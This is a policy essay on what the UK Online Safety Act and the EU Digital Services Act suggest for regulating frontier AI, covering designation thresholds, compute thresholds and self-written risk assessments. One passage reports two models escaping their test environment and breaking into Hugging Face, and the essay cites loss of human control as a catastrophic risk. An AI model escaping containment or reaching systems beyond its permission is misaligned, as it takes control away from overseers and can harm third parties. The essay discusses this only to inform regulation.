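# What the UK Online Safety Act and the EU Digital Services Act teach about regulating frontier AI

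## How the two platform laws work and what rules exist for frontier AI

The Online Safety Act (OSA) is a 2023 UK law that requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU regulation on online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or spread what other people post and sell. It puts extra duties on the largest platforms and search engines. Under both laws, a company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, and a regulator can demand information from the company and fine it.

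Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules use many of the same tools as the platform laws, including risk assessments that companies write themselves, codes of practice and fines. But the AI rules are newer, and the EU's power to enforce its AI rules dates only from August 2026. Under the platform laws, companies have already filed assessments, regulators have issued fines, and several companies have gone to court. That record is useful evidence of how these tools work in practice, provided that platforms and AI developers are alike in the ways that matter.

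### From duty to fine in the UK

The OSA applies to search services and to "user-to-user" services, where one person can come across what another has posted. These include social networks, forums and dating apps. The company can be based anywhere, provided the service has a link with the UK.

Under section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, every user-to-user provider must first carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment for illegal content, which is its own written account of the harms its service could cause and how likely and severe they are. Most of what the provider must examine concerns how the service works, including who uses it, how fast its algorithms spread content, and whether its business model raises or lowers the risk. The provider must also do a new assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation.

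Section 10 then requires "proportionate measures" against the risks. These can cover algorithms, moderation, user controls and staff policies, and what counts as proportionate depends on the assessment's findings and the provider's size and capacity. Services that children are likely to use have parallel duties for content harmful to children. Part of the duty to reduce risk applies only to risks "as identified in the most recent" assessment, so a company that overlooks a risk has a weaker duty to reduce it, unless the regulator rejects the assessment as inadequate.

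That regulator is Ofcom, which also supervises British broadcasting and telecoms. It writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as having met the duties they cover. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom defines that revenue as global income from the relevant parts of regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025), so a conglomerate's unrelated businesses are excluded. Senior managers can be criminally liable if they fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's information requests, according to the UK government's *Online Safety Act: explainer* (2025). In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court for orders that cut a service off from payments, advertising or internet access, which Ofcom's *New rules for online services* calls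 "business disruption measures".

### From duty to fine in the EU

The DSA sets duties in tiers. All intermediaries have some basic duties, hosting services have more, online platforms have more still, and very large platforms and search engines have the most. The European Commission designates services as very large once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it enforces the extra duties on them itself. National authorities supervise the smaller services.

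Only this top tier has to assess systemic risk, and the DSA never defines the term. Article 34 instead lists four kinds of harm to society:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
- damage to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

A very large service must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" these risks at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2022) also requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year, which ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company must appoint a head of compliance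 who reports directly to its management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. It must also publish its risk assessment and audit reports, but may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents, order access to data and algorithms, interview people and inspect premises. In a formal case, it may issue preliminary findings, in which it says it thinks the company broke the law, before making a final decision. The company can also settle by offering binding commitments. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists maximum penalties of 6% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach, 1% for procedural failures such as giving misleading information, and 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay in putting things right. A court can suspend a service temporarily,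 but only as a last resort and where the breach involves criminal offences that threaten life or safety.

### Systems more than posts

Both laws deal mainly with how platforms identify and reduce risks, rather than with taking down bad posts. In February 2026, for example, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly identified the risks of an addictive design or acted on them. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* (2026), the complaint concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. It did not depend on any of the videos being harmful.

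MediaLaws' *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA* (2026) describes liability under the OSA as "for failures of process, not for content". A particular post can still be used in a case as evidence of what the company's systems missed. In the DSA's lower tiers, by contrast, liability often depends on individual items, because a sufficiently detailed notice about an illegal post gives the host knowledge of it, and a host that knows and does nothing can lose its legal immunity. The DSA's system-level duties apply to the top tier.

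The British approach came from Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped to create Ofcom. In early 2018 they began publishing blog posts that proposed a statutory "duty of care" for social media companies. They borrowed the idea from the law on physical places. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, gives British employers a general duty to protect the people in their workplaces, without listing every hazard. In *Online harm reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) argued that a social network is likewise a quasi-public place, "like an office, bar, or theme park", and that what happens there follows from corporate decisions about software, terms of service and staffing, so whoever makes those decisions should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks. On this view, the long argument over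 whether Facebook is a publisher or a neutral carrier was a distraction.

Woods and Perrin also proposed a method taken from pollution control. The regulator and the company agree on a test for a harm and run it. The company spends money to reduce the harm, and then they run the test again. If the harm does not fall, or the company will not cooperate, the regulator imposes sanctions. Where the science is unsettled, Woods and Perrin relied on a version of the precautionary principle that UK officials worked out in 2002. It lets a possibly harmful activity go ahead "at risk" while evidence accumulates.

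The government adopted the duty of care in its 2019 White Paper and kept it at the core of the later Bill, according to the Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that published the original posts. Woods and Perrin had wanted the regulator to look at harms to democracy and national security as well, but Parliament narrowed the duty, and the OSA's risk duties cover only illegal content and content harmful to children.

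### The rules for frontier AI in December 2026

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the law most similar to the platform laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The term comes from the DSA but has a different meaning in the AI Act. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, comparing the two laws, notes that the AI Act, unlike the DSA, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, with a significant effect on the EU market, that can spread at scale along the chain of products built on them. AI developers are therefore responsible for any large-scale harm their models' abilities make possible, rather than for a list of harms, as very large platforms are. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)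 reports that the Commission's examples include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

Article 55 gives developers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. And they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. As with platforms, developers can rely on a code of practice to show they comply.

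These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and have a model withdrawn from the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

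California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach. Each company writes its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the company departs from it.

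New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The UK has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from the leading developers under voluntary agreements. The OSA covers some AI products that work as search engines or let users share content, but it does not require anyone to check for dangers such as whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

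The maximum fines under these laws differ widely. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, all of it from one regulated service, could be fined up to about $1 billion under the OSA, $600 million under the DSA and $300 million under the AI Act. A violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, or roughly an hour's revenue.

### Where platforms and frontier models differ

Woods and Perrin's cycle of testing, spending and retesting needs harms that can be measured repeatedly. On platforms, frauds, threats and abusive images turn up every day, users notice and complain, and a regulator can survey the public each year. Some of these harms are permanent for the victim, but society gets another chance, because the company can fix the recommender system after the first cases and everyone can see whether the number falls. The worst harms that people fear from frontier AI, such as an engineered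 pathogen or a system that escapes human control, would be rare and perhaps irreversible, so there is no yearly count to reduce. A clean record could mean that the safeguards work or that nothing has tested them yet. Letting an activity proceed "at risk" is also much harder to justify when the first failure might leave no chance to correct it.

AI models also cause ordinary, frequent harms, and near misses give some evidence about the rare ones. This is why incident reporting matters more in AI law than in platform law. But regulators still have to judge predictions about catastrophic risk, while they can often check results when regulating platforms.

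Platforms and frontier models also differ in when they can cause harm. A platform hurts people while the public is using it, so the OSA's duties concern the service as it operates in the UK, and the Act exempts the parts of a service that a business runs purely for internal use. That exemption is sensible for a staff message board, but it would leave a serious gap in a law on frontier models, because a model can be dangerous during training or in internal deployment, when the developer uses it inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

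The AI Act only partly closes this gap. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation before a model first reaches the market. The Act has an exception for models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes clear that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. But the Act also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. A developer whose newest model spends months writing the company's code and running its experiments could argue that this use counts as either internal processes or research and development. California's law is clearer because it requires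 large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The OSA covers tens of thousands of services at least, from Facebook to hobby forums, while perhaps a dozen companies build frontier models. The European Commission says in its *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code's safety chapter matters only to a "small number of providers". Ofcom cannot get to know each of its services, so it has to write general codes and choose which cases to pursue. An AI regulator could in principle know every developer, read every assessment and send its own experts to test every important model. That makes the DSA's top tier, with direct supervision of a short list of designated companies, a closer match for AI than the OSA's broad coverage. But a regulator with so few companies to oversee has little basis for comparing them, and it depends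 heavily on what they choose to tell it.

Because of these differences, a tool's success on platforms does not settle whether to copy it into AI law. Three questions help to decide. The most basic is whether the regulator learns of the risk in time, since a report that arrives after a model has escaped its test environment is much less useful than one that arrives before. The second is whether the company can tell what compliance requires. "Suitable and sufficient" means little until somebody shows what a sufficient assessment looks like, and nobody has much practice assessing catastrophic AI risk. The third is whether the company changes its behaviour once the regulator is informed and the requirements are clear.

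## Which companies are covered

Lawmakers who want to put the heaviest duties on the riskiest companies use proxies to identify them, because risk itself is hard to measure. The DSA uses the number of users, the OSA uses the number of users and the presence of certain features, and the main AI laws use the number of computing operations that went into training a model.

### Designation under the DSA

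Online platforms and search engines, apart from the smallest, must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. Once the Commission designates a service for reaching 45 million users, the company has four months to meet the extra duties. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023. The addition of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 brought the total to 28, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. A company can ask the EU courts to annul its designation.

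Zalando, a German online fashion shop, challenged its designation as a very large online platform in June 2023. It sells its own stock and also lets other merchants sell through a "Partner Program", and it argued that only the second business was an online platform under the DSA. The Commission had counted all 83.3 million of its users. Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the value of its partners' sales, according to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, agreed that only the partner business was an online platform but dismissed the case. Zalando couldn't separate the users who had seen partners' products from those who hadn't, so the Commission was entitled to count everyone. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method makes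 the law's application "incoherent" and "uneven". The complaint seems fair, since the two methods gave such different totals for the same shop.

Amazon had reported more than 45 million users (Pingen 2025, *GC*), so it challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the rule violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. It lost in November 2025. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), lawmakers have broad discretion, and a service with that many users may expose a great many people to illegal content, so the threshold is "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate". This test is easy to meet because the judges only had to decide whether audience size was a defensible measure of risk, not whether it was a good one.

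Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, argued that it did not pose the systemic risks the DSA was written for, according to ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group that intervened in the case. The Commission dropped the designation in 2025, but Stripchat continued its case. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports the company's claim that new user data showed it should never have been designated. The General Court rejected the case in October 2026.

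By then no company had overturned a DSA designation. Zalando and Amazon had appealed to the higher court, and three other pornographic sites were waiting for a first ruling, according to Peers's (2026) running list in *Digital Services Act*. The lawsuits have also done little to delay the duties. Amazon briefly won an order postponing its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the higher court overturned that order, and the pornographic sites' requests for similar orders failed.

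### Small services under the OSA

The OSA covers providers of any size. According to MediaLaws, the DSA exempts micro and small businesses from the duties specific to platforms, while the OSA only reduces its duties for small providers. The UK government's impact assessment for the Bill estimated that the law would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, including 25,000 in the UK. It estimated that 80% of the UK providers were micro-businesses, with fewer than ten employees. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites these figures to argue that a law designed around algorithmic social media is unlikely to fit most of the services it covers.

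The UK Online Safety Act covers volunteer-run forums. Someone who runs a message board for model railways has to write a risk assessment, keep it up to date and work out which of Ofcom's measures apply, and could in theory be fined up to £18 million for failing to comply. Critics say this discourages people from running small, low-risk forums. Ofcom can ask less of a small site, but the volunteer still has to read the guidance to find out what is required.

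The argument against a size threshold is that small sites can be very dangerous. A forum where a few thousand people encourage each other towards suicide may do more harm than a shopping site with 30 million customers. If the OSA had a size threshold, the owners of such a forum would have no duties under it, and they could deliberately stay below the threshold. When Ofcom proposed size thresholds for the Act's extra duties in 2024, the Secretary of State objected that Amazon would probably be covered and Pornhub would not, and that "small but risky services are not covered". Johnson's (2025) judgment in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* made these exchanges public.

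Both sides have a point, but the Act already contains a partial remedy. Ministers can exempt a type of service if they consider its risk of harm low, so they could exempt the railway forum and leave the suicide forum fully covered.

### The categories and the Wikipedia case

The OSA gives "categorised" services duties beyond the general ones. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published on 10 July 2026, lists these services in three groups.

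| Category | Threshold, in monthly UK users | Services on the July 2026 register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million, with a system that recommends content; or more than 7 million, with a recommender and a way to forward or share posts | 11, including Facebook, TikTok, WhatsApp and Reddit |
| 2A | More than 7 million, for general search engines | 4: Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT's search function and Facebook's Feed Deep Dive |
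| 2B | More than 3 million, with direct messaging | 24, including Discord, Airbnb, Mumsnet and Pornhub |

Category 1 services have the heaviest duties. They must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users, protect journalistic and democratic content, and act against fraudulent advertising. These duties were meant for services with a lot of influence over public debate, where posts can go viral.

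Wikipedia, with about 26 million UK users a month, looked as if it might qualify. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, said the identity rules could not work on an encyclopedia whose volunteers edit each other's sentences. Eleven people wrote the first sentence of the article on Elizabeth II, so hiding the words of unverified users would leave nonsense. The site also seemed low-risk. In 2024 the foundation received 664 requests to remove material across all its projects and had to comply with four. TikTok, by comparison, received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items.

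Officials had foreseen the problem. Ofcom's definition of a recommender system was broad enough to cover almost any site that organises content, as a group of mid-sized platforms, including Wikimedia, warned in April 2024. Civil servants considered leaving out charities, sites without paid advertising, or recommenders that weren't "integral" to a service. They decided that each change might open a loophole without more research by Ofcom, which believed it had no legal power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. The minister responsible, Baroness Jones, agreed "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act".

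Wikimedia sued in May 2025 and lost that August. The judge, Mr Justice Johnson, held that ministers may reasonably choose a broad rule even if it catches some harmless cases. But he accepted that such rules usually belong in systems like benefits or immigration, where officials make huge numbers of decisions. Category 1 would probably have fewer than 20 members, so Parliament could have let Ofcom decide case by case, but it had chosen fixed criteria, and ministers had to follow them. He added that his ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia.

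Wikimedia did not appeal. In July 2026 Ofcom left Wikipedia out of Category 1, based on what the foundation's lawyer calls "a novel reading of the law" (Bradley-Schmieg, 2026, *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*). Wikipedia is instead on a watch list of services that have at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1. Services on the list have no extra duties for now.

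The register came out about a year late. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes the delay to the lawsuit, but the court took only about three months to deal with it. Ofcom then took another eleven months to adjust its plans in light of the judgment, issue provisional decisions, hear the companies' responses and publish the register. Many of the most important extra duties still cannot start until Ofcom finishes the codes of practice and guidance, which it has promised by mid-2027, more than three and a half years after the Act became law. Appeals may cause further delays, because a company that appeals against its place on the register has its extra duties suspended until the appeal ends, according to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026).

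### How the AI laws use training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform in creating a model. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is not especially dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its capabilities or number of business users.

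California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, have the full set of duties. This revenue test protects start-ups, but it would also exempt from the full duties a company that trained a very powerful model with investors' money and had not sold much yet. That company would have to report critical safety incidents, but not publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

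Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate its compute with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, therefore needs

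6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. With the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The main advantage of a threshold based on a model's size and training data is that the developer chooses both before training begins, so it can tell a regulator in advance that the model will cross the threshold. A threshold based on user numbers can't be applied until the public is using the model, and designation can be slow even then. OpenAI reported 120 million EU users for ChatGPT in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but the Commission did not designate it, as a search engine, until August 2026. An unreleased model has no public users, however capable it is,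 so a law based on audience size would not cover it.

But compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train with less of it. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of them, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. And if better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in four years.

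Reasoning models are a problem for a different reason. They use extra computation on hard questions at run time, and none of that counts as training. The same model can be far more capable for a user who can pay to run it for hours.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold, but the model may gain much of the larger model's skill. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which raises the total somewhat, but they do not clearly count the much larger amount used to train the original model.

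### Which lessons carry over

The DSA cases suggest that a developer would struggle to persuade an EU court that 10^25 operations is an unlawful threshold. A dispute over what to count is more likely, as in Zalando's case. Developers may disagree with the AI Office about synthetic data, abandoned training runs, or a model that one company trained and another modified. The AI Office should publish a counting method before such a case arises. The Zalando ruling also provides a sensible default, which is to count all operations if a company's records cannot separate those that count from those that don't.

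Delays like the UK's would matter more for AI than they did for platforms, because a developer can release several new models in the time Ofcom took to finish its register. An AI law should therefore keep duties in force during an appeal, as has happened in practice under the DSA, rather than suspend them automatically, as the OSA does. It should also let the regulator gather technical evidence before the thresholds are final, so that officials don't have to apply a definition they already know is too broad.

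The OSA's problem of covering too many small services mostly doesn't arise with frontier AI, because hobbyists do not train models with 10^25 operations. It could arise if lawmakers lowered the threshold far enough to cover distilled models, since the law would then also cover universities and small firms whose models are harmless. Because there are so few frontier developers, it makes more sense to keep the threshold high and let the regulator add or remove individual models, as the AI Act does.

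That flexibility makes designations harder to defend, because a regulator that relies on judgement has to justify its reasoning, while one that relies on a number mainly has to show that the company reached it. The Commission has already lost such an argument under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the market power of the largest platforms, which also lets companies contest a designation based on numbers. A court found that the Commission had not properly made its case for designating Meta's Marketplace (Euronews, 2026). To designate a small but dangerous AI model, the AI Office would need test results good enough to withstand the same kind of challenge.

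## Risk assessments written by the companies

Once the Commission designates a service under the DSA, the company that runs it has to assess the service's risks. The company is the obvious choice for this job because it knows the product and holds the data. But it also pays for any safeguards the assessment shows to be necessary, so it has a reason to rate the risks low.

### One year under the DSA

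The yearly cycle starts with the company listing how the design, normal operation or misuse of its service could cause or worsen each of the four kinds of harm in Article 34. A marketplace might list unsafe toys, and a video app might list children scrolling late into the night. The company has to examine its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data, as well as what its users post.

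The company then analyses each risk by estimating how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. Many companies rate each risk twice, first without any safeguards ("inherent" risk) and then with them ("residual" risk). Pinterest, for example, rated the spread of illegal content in 2024 as "possible" and its severity as "significant", which came to a medium inherent risk. With its controls included, it rated the residual risk as low. This example comes from *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin that compares social media platforms' first two rounds of reports.

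To mitigate the risks it has identified, the company can change the design of the service, adjust its algorithms, moderate content differently or add protections for children, among other things, under Article 35. The DSA doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or clearly require a company to deal with every risk it finds. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that both the DSA and the AI Act let the company choose which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision.

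Finally, the company sends its report to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is based. It publishes the report only after the auditor has finished. The first 19 services did their assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, a company that assesses a new feature before launch must also submit and publish that assessment.

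### The British version

The OSA sets no fixed yearly cycle for its "suitable and sufficient" risk assessments, but a significant change to the service requires a new one. Ofcom can demand copies of the assessments, but the public mostly can't see them. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request about Meta's assessments of risks to children because another statute bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business while regulating it. Category 1 services will have to summarise their findings for users once their extra duties start.

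In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 of the companies' risk assessments, more than 10,000 pages in all, and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns (Ofcom, 2026). All 11 sent revised versions or more information. Ofcom thought Snapchat's first revision still understated how likely illegal content was on its service. Snapchat reassessed every harm and changed its ratings "across the board" only after Ofcom said it was considering enforcement.

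Many of the measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm, so a company that rates a risk as low avoids the measures attached to it. Ofcom challenged Snapchat's ratings and thereby made it responsible for more safeguards, without having to prove that anyone had been harmed. Ofcom said it would next examine whether the safeguards work.

### What outside readers found

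Because the DSA's assessments are public, researchers have been able to compare them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) covers the first reports from all 19 services. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers three rounds, from 2023 to 2025, but only for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL concentrated on fundamental rights and judged the reports against recommendations it had helped to write. Despite these differences, the two organisations found much the same faults. Both want stricter assessments, and both could read only the published versions, without the confidential passages.

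The companies described many risks too vaguely to check. TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "medium" in 2025 and listed the five rights it considered most relevant, but did not explain how badly or how often its service affected any of them. Facebook wrote that its moderation could harm free expression through "over-enforcement" and its reviewers' limited language skills. ECNL objected that Facebook never reported whether either problem had occurred that year. The reports got easier to read over the three rounds, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

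The companies also wrote much more about what users post than about how their own products work. Snap's first assessment included seven pages on physical and mental well-being, but according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, it mostly discussed harmful content and did not address how disappearing messages, or a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts, might add to the risk. X said it operated in a "multi-platform risk environment" where bad actors may stay a step ahead. Watolla argues that this wording shifts responsibility from the company to the people who misuse its service.

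The shortage of useful numbers was perhaps the most serious fault. To show that its moderation worked, TikTok cited the number of items it removed before anyone reported them. But a large number of removals could result from good detection or from a large amount of illegal content, and TikTok gave no estimate of how much it had missed. X reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts it had labelled as having restricted reach, and that about 1% of those appeals succeeded. X took this to mean roughly 99% accuracy. But for every 10,000 labelled posts, there were about 200 appeals and two reversals. Users did not appeal the other 9,800, so the appeal results don't show whether X labelled those posts correctly.

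TikTok claimed that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate, yet in the first half of 2025 it restored about 1.3 million of the roughly 3 million items whose removal users had appealed, or 43%. Both figures could be right, although ECNL treats the 43% as a high error rate that TikTok should have explained. If TikTok removed 100 million items and got 98% of them right, it would still make 2 million mistakes, and the users whose content was wrongly removed would be the most likely to appeal. TikTok could have explained this in its assessment, using the real totals, but it didn't.

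Sometimes the company had better evidence than it published. TikTok's first assessment presented a daily screen-time tool as a protection for minors, without considering whether it worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points to documents from American lawsuits showing that TikTok's own staff expected such tools to do little about problematic use. The institute recommends that assessments include user surveys and summaries of product experiment results. This seems the most useful of its proposals, since platforms constantly test design changes on groups of users to see what keeps them watching, and the same experiments could measure harm.

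### Ratings that cannot be compared

Readers can't easily get around these gaps by comparing companies' ratings, because the companies use different scales. Watolla found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. "Tier 1" means a critical or high residual risk at X but the mildest rating at Meta.

Meta's 2024 ratings for illegal content show how much depends on the step from inherent to residual risk:

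| Risk | Facebook, before and after safeguards | Instagram, before and after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Facebook's risk assessment rated child sexual abuse material three tiers above copyright and trademark infringement before accounting for safeguards, and in the same tier afterward. The equal final ratings could be correct if Facebook's safeguards against abuse material are extremely good. To judge that, a reader would need to know how much of the material gets past them, which the rating alone doesn't show.

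It is also hard to compare reports over time, because companies can change their categories. In its 2025 reports, Meta softened its wording on enforcement and moved hate speech into broader categories, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*.

Regulators could have fixed much of this by publishing a common method. The DSA requires the Board to report every year on the most prominent risks and on "best practices" for reducing them. The Board's first report, in November 2025, summarised what companies and civil-society groups had written and named no best practices. Watolla criticises the report for listing measures without assessing whether they worked, and for not showing which risks were most common or where. Watolla also complains that the Board ignored foreseeable risks and covered only those that had already happened. This complaint is weaker,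 because in the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board declines to give an overview of risks "that would have materialised", which suggests the opposite.

The Board's second report, in July 2026, drew on the assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, and sorted measures by type of service. But the Board again declined to call any practice "best" or even "good", and warned companies not to treat anything in the report as guidance on compliance. After three years, companies still had no official example of a good assessment to follow, which gave those that wanted to do the minimum an excuse. Jóźwiak reports in *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* that researchers at a workshop in March 2025 observed that the platforms seemed "largely unfazed" by the duty and generally did whatever was easiest.

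### How the Commission tested Temu's assessment

The Commission can read the confidential versions and check them against its own evidence. In May 2026 it fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million because the company's 2024 assessment had not properly dealt with the risk of illegal products. Investigators did not have to rely on Temu's figures because test purchases had already shown that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods, including baby toys and small electronics.

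The decision is the clearest statement so far of what the Commission expects. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service. The European Outdoor Group, a trade body for makers of outdoor equipment, reports that the Commission also found that Temu had underestimated how often its customers encountered illegal products and had not properly assessed how its recommender system and paid influencers could spread them.

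These faults imply that a sufficient assessment must use data from the service itself, give an estimate of frequency that holds up when outsiders check it, and cover the company's own design and marketing. These requirements are close to the standards the Knight-Georgetown Institute and ECNL had asked for. EUbusiness reports that the Commission treated the failure as serious in its own right because risk assessment is "one of the cornerstones" of the DSA.

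The Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan in October 2026, two years after opening the case and more than a year after issuing its preliminary findings. Temu promised an analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" to show whether its safeguards reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

A better risk assessment will not be enough. In November the Commission issued new preliminary findings on Temu's safeguards. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu had correctly identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk products but did not prioritize them in its physical checks. Temu asked sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often didn't check those it requested.

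### Four reports on Meta's scam advertisements

The case against Meta concerns a risk that the company knew about and kept reporting. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. A typical scam shows a public figure, often in an AI-generated or altered video, who appears to have made money from an investment. Clicking on it leads to a fraudulent page that asks for payment details. Millions of these advertisements had received billions of views in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

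Meta did consider fraud, and in its 2024 reports it added its own category, "Deceptive and Misleading", to the four in the DSA. The Commission objects that Meta did not look closely enough at the tactics scammers kept using, or properly assess how likely or severe the harm was. It also thinks Meta's safeguards were too weak, because the company did not do enough to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports, which the Commission takes as evidence that the company failed to learn from experience.

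An unchanged risk doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Scammers adapt, and AI has made fake videos much cheaper to produce, so Meta might have had to work harder each year just to keep the problem at the same level. Meta can make that argument in its reply, and the Commission has not reached a final decision. If the argument is true, Meta should be able to support it with figures on how many scams it blocked, how many got through and what happened when it tightened its checks. The Commission suggests obvious next steps, including verifying advertisers' identities and sharing warning signs with banks.

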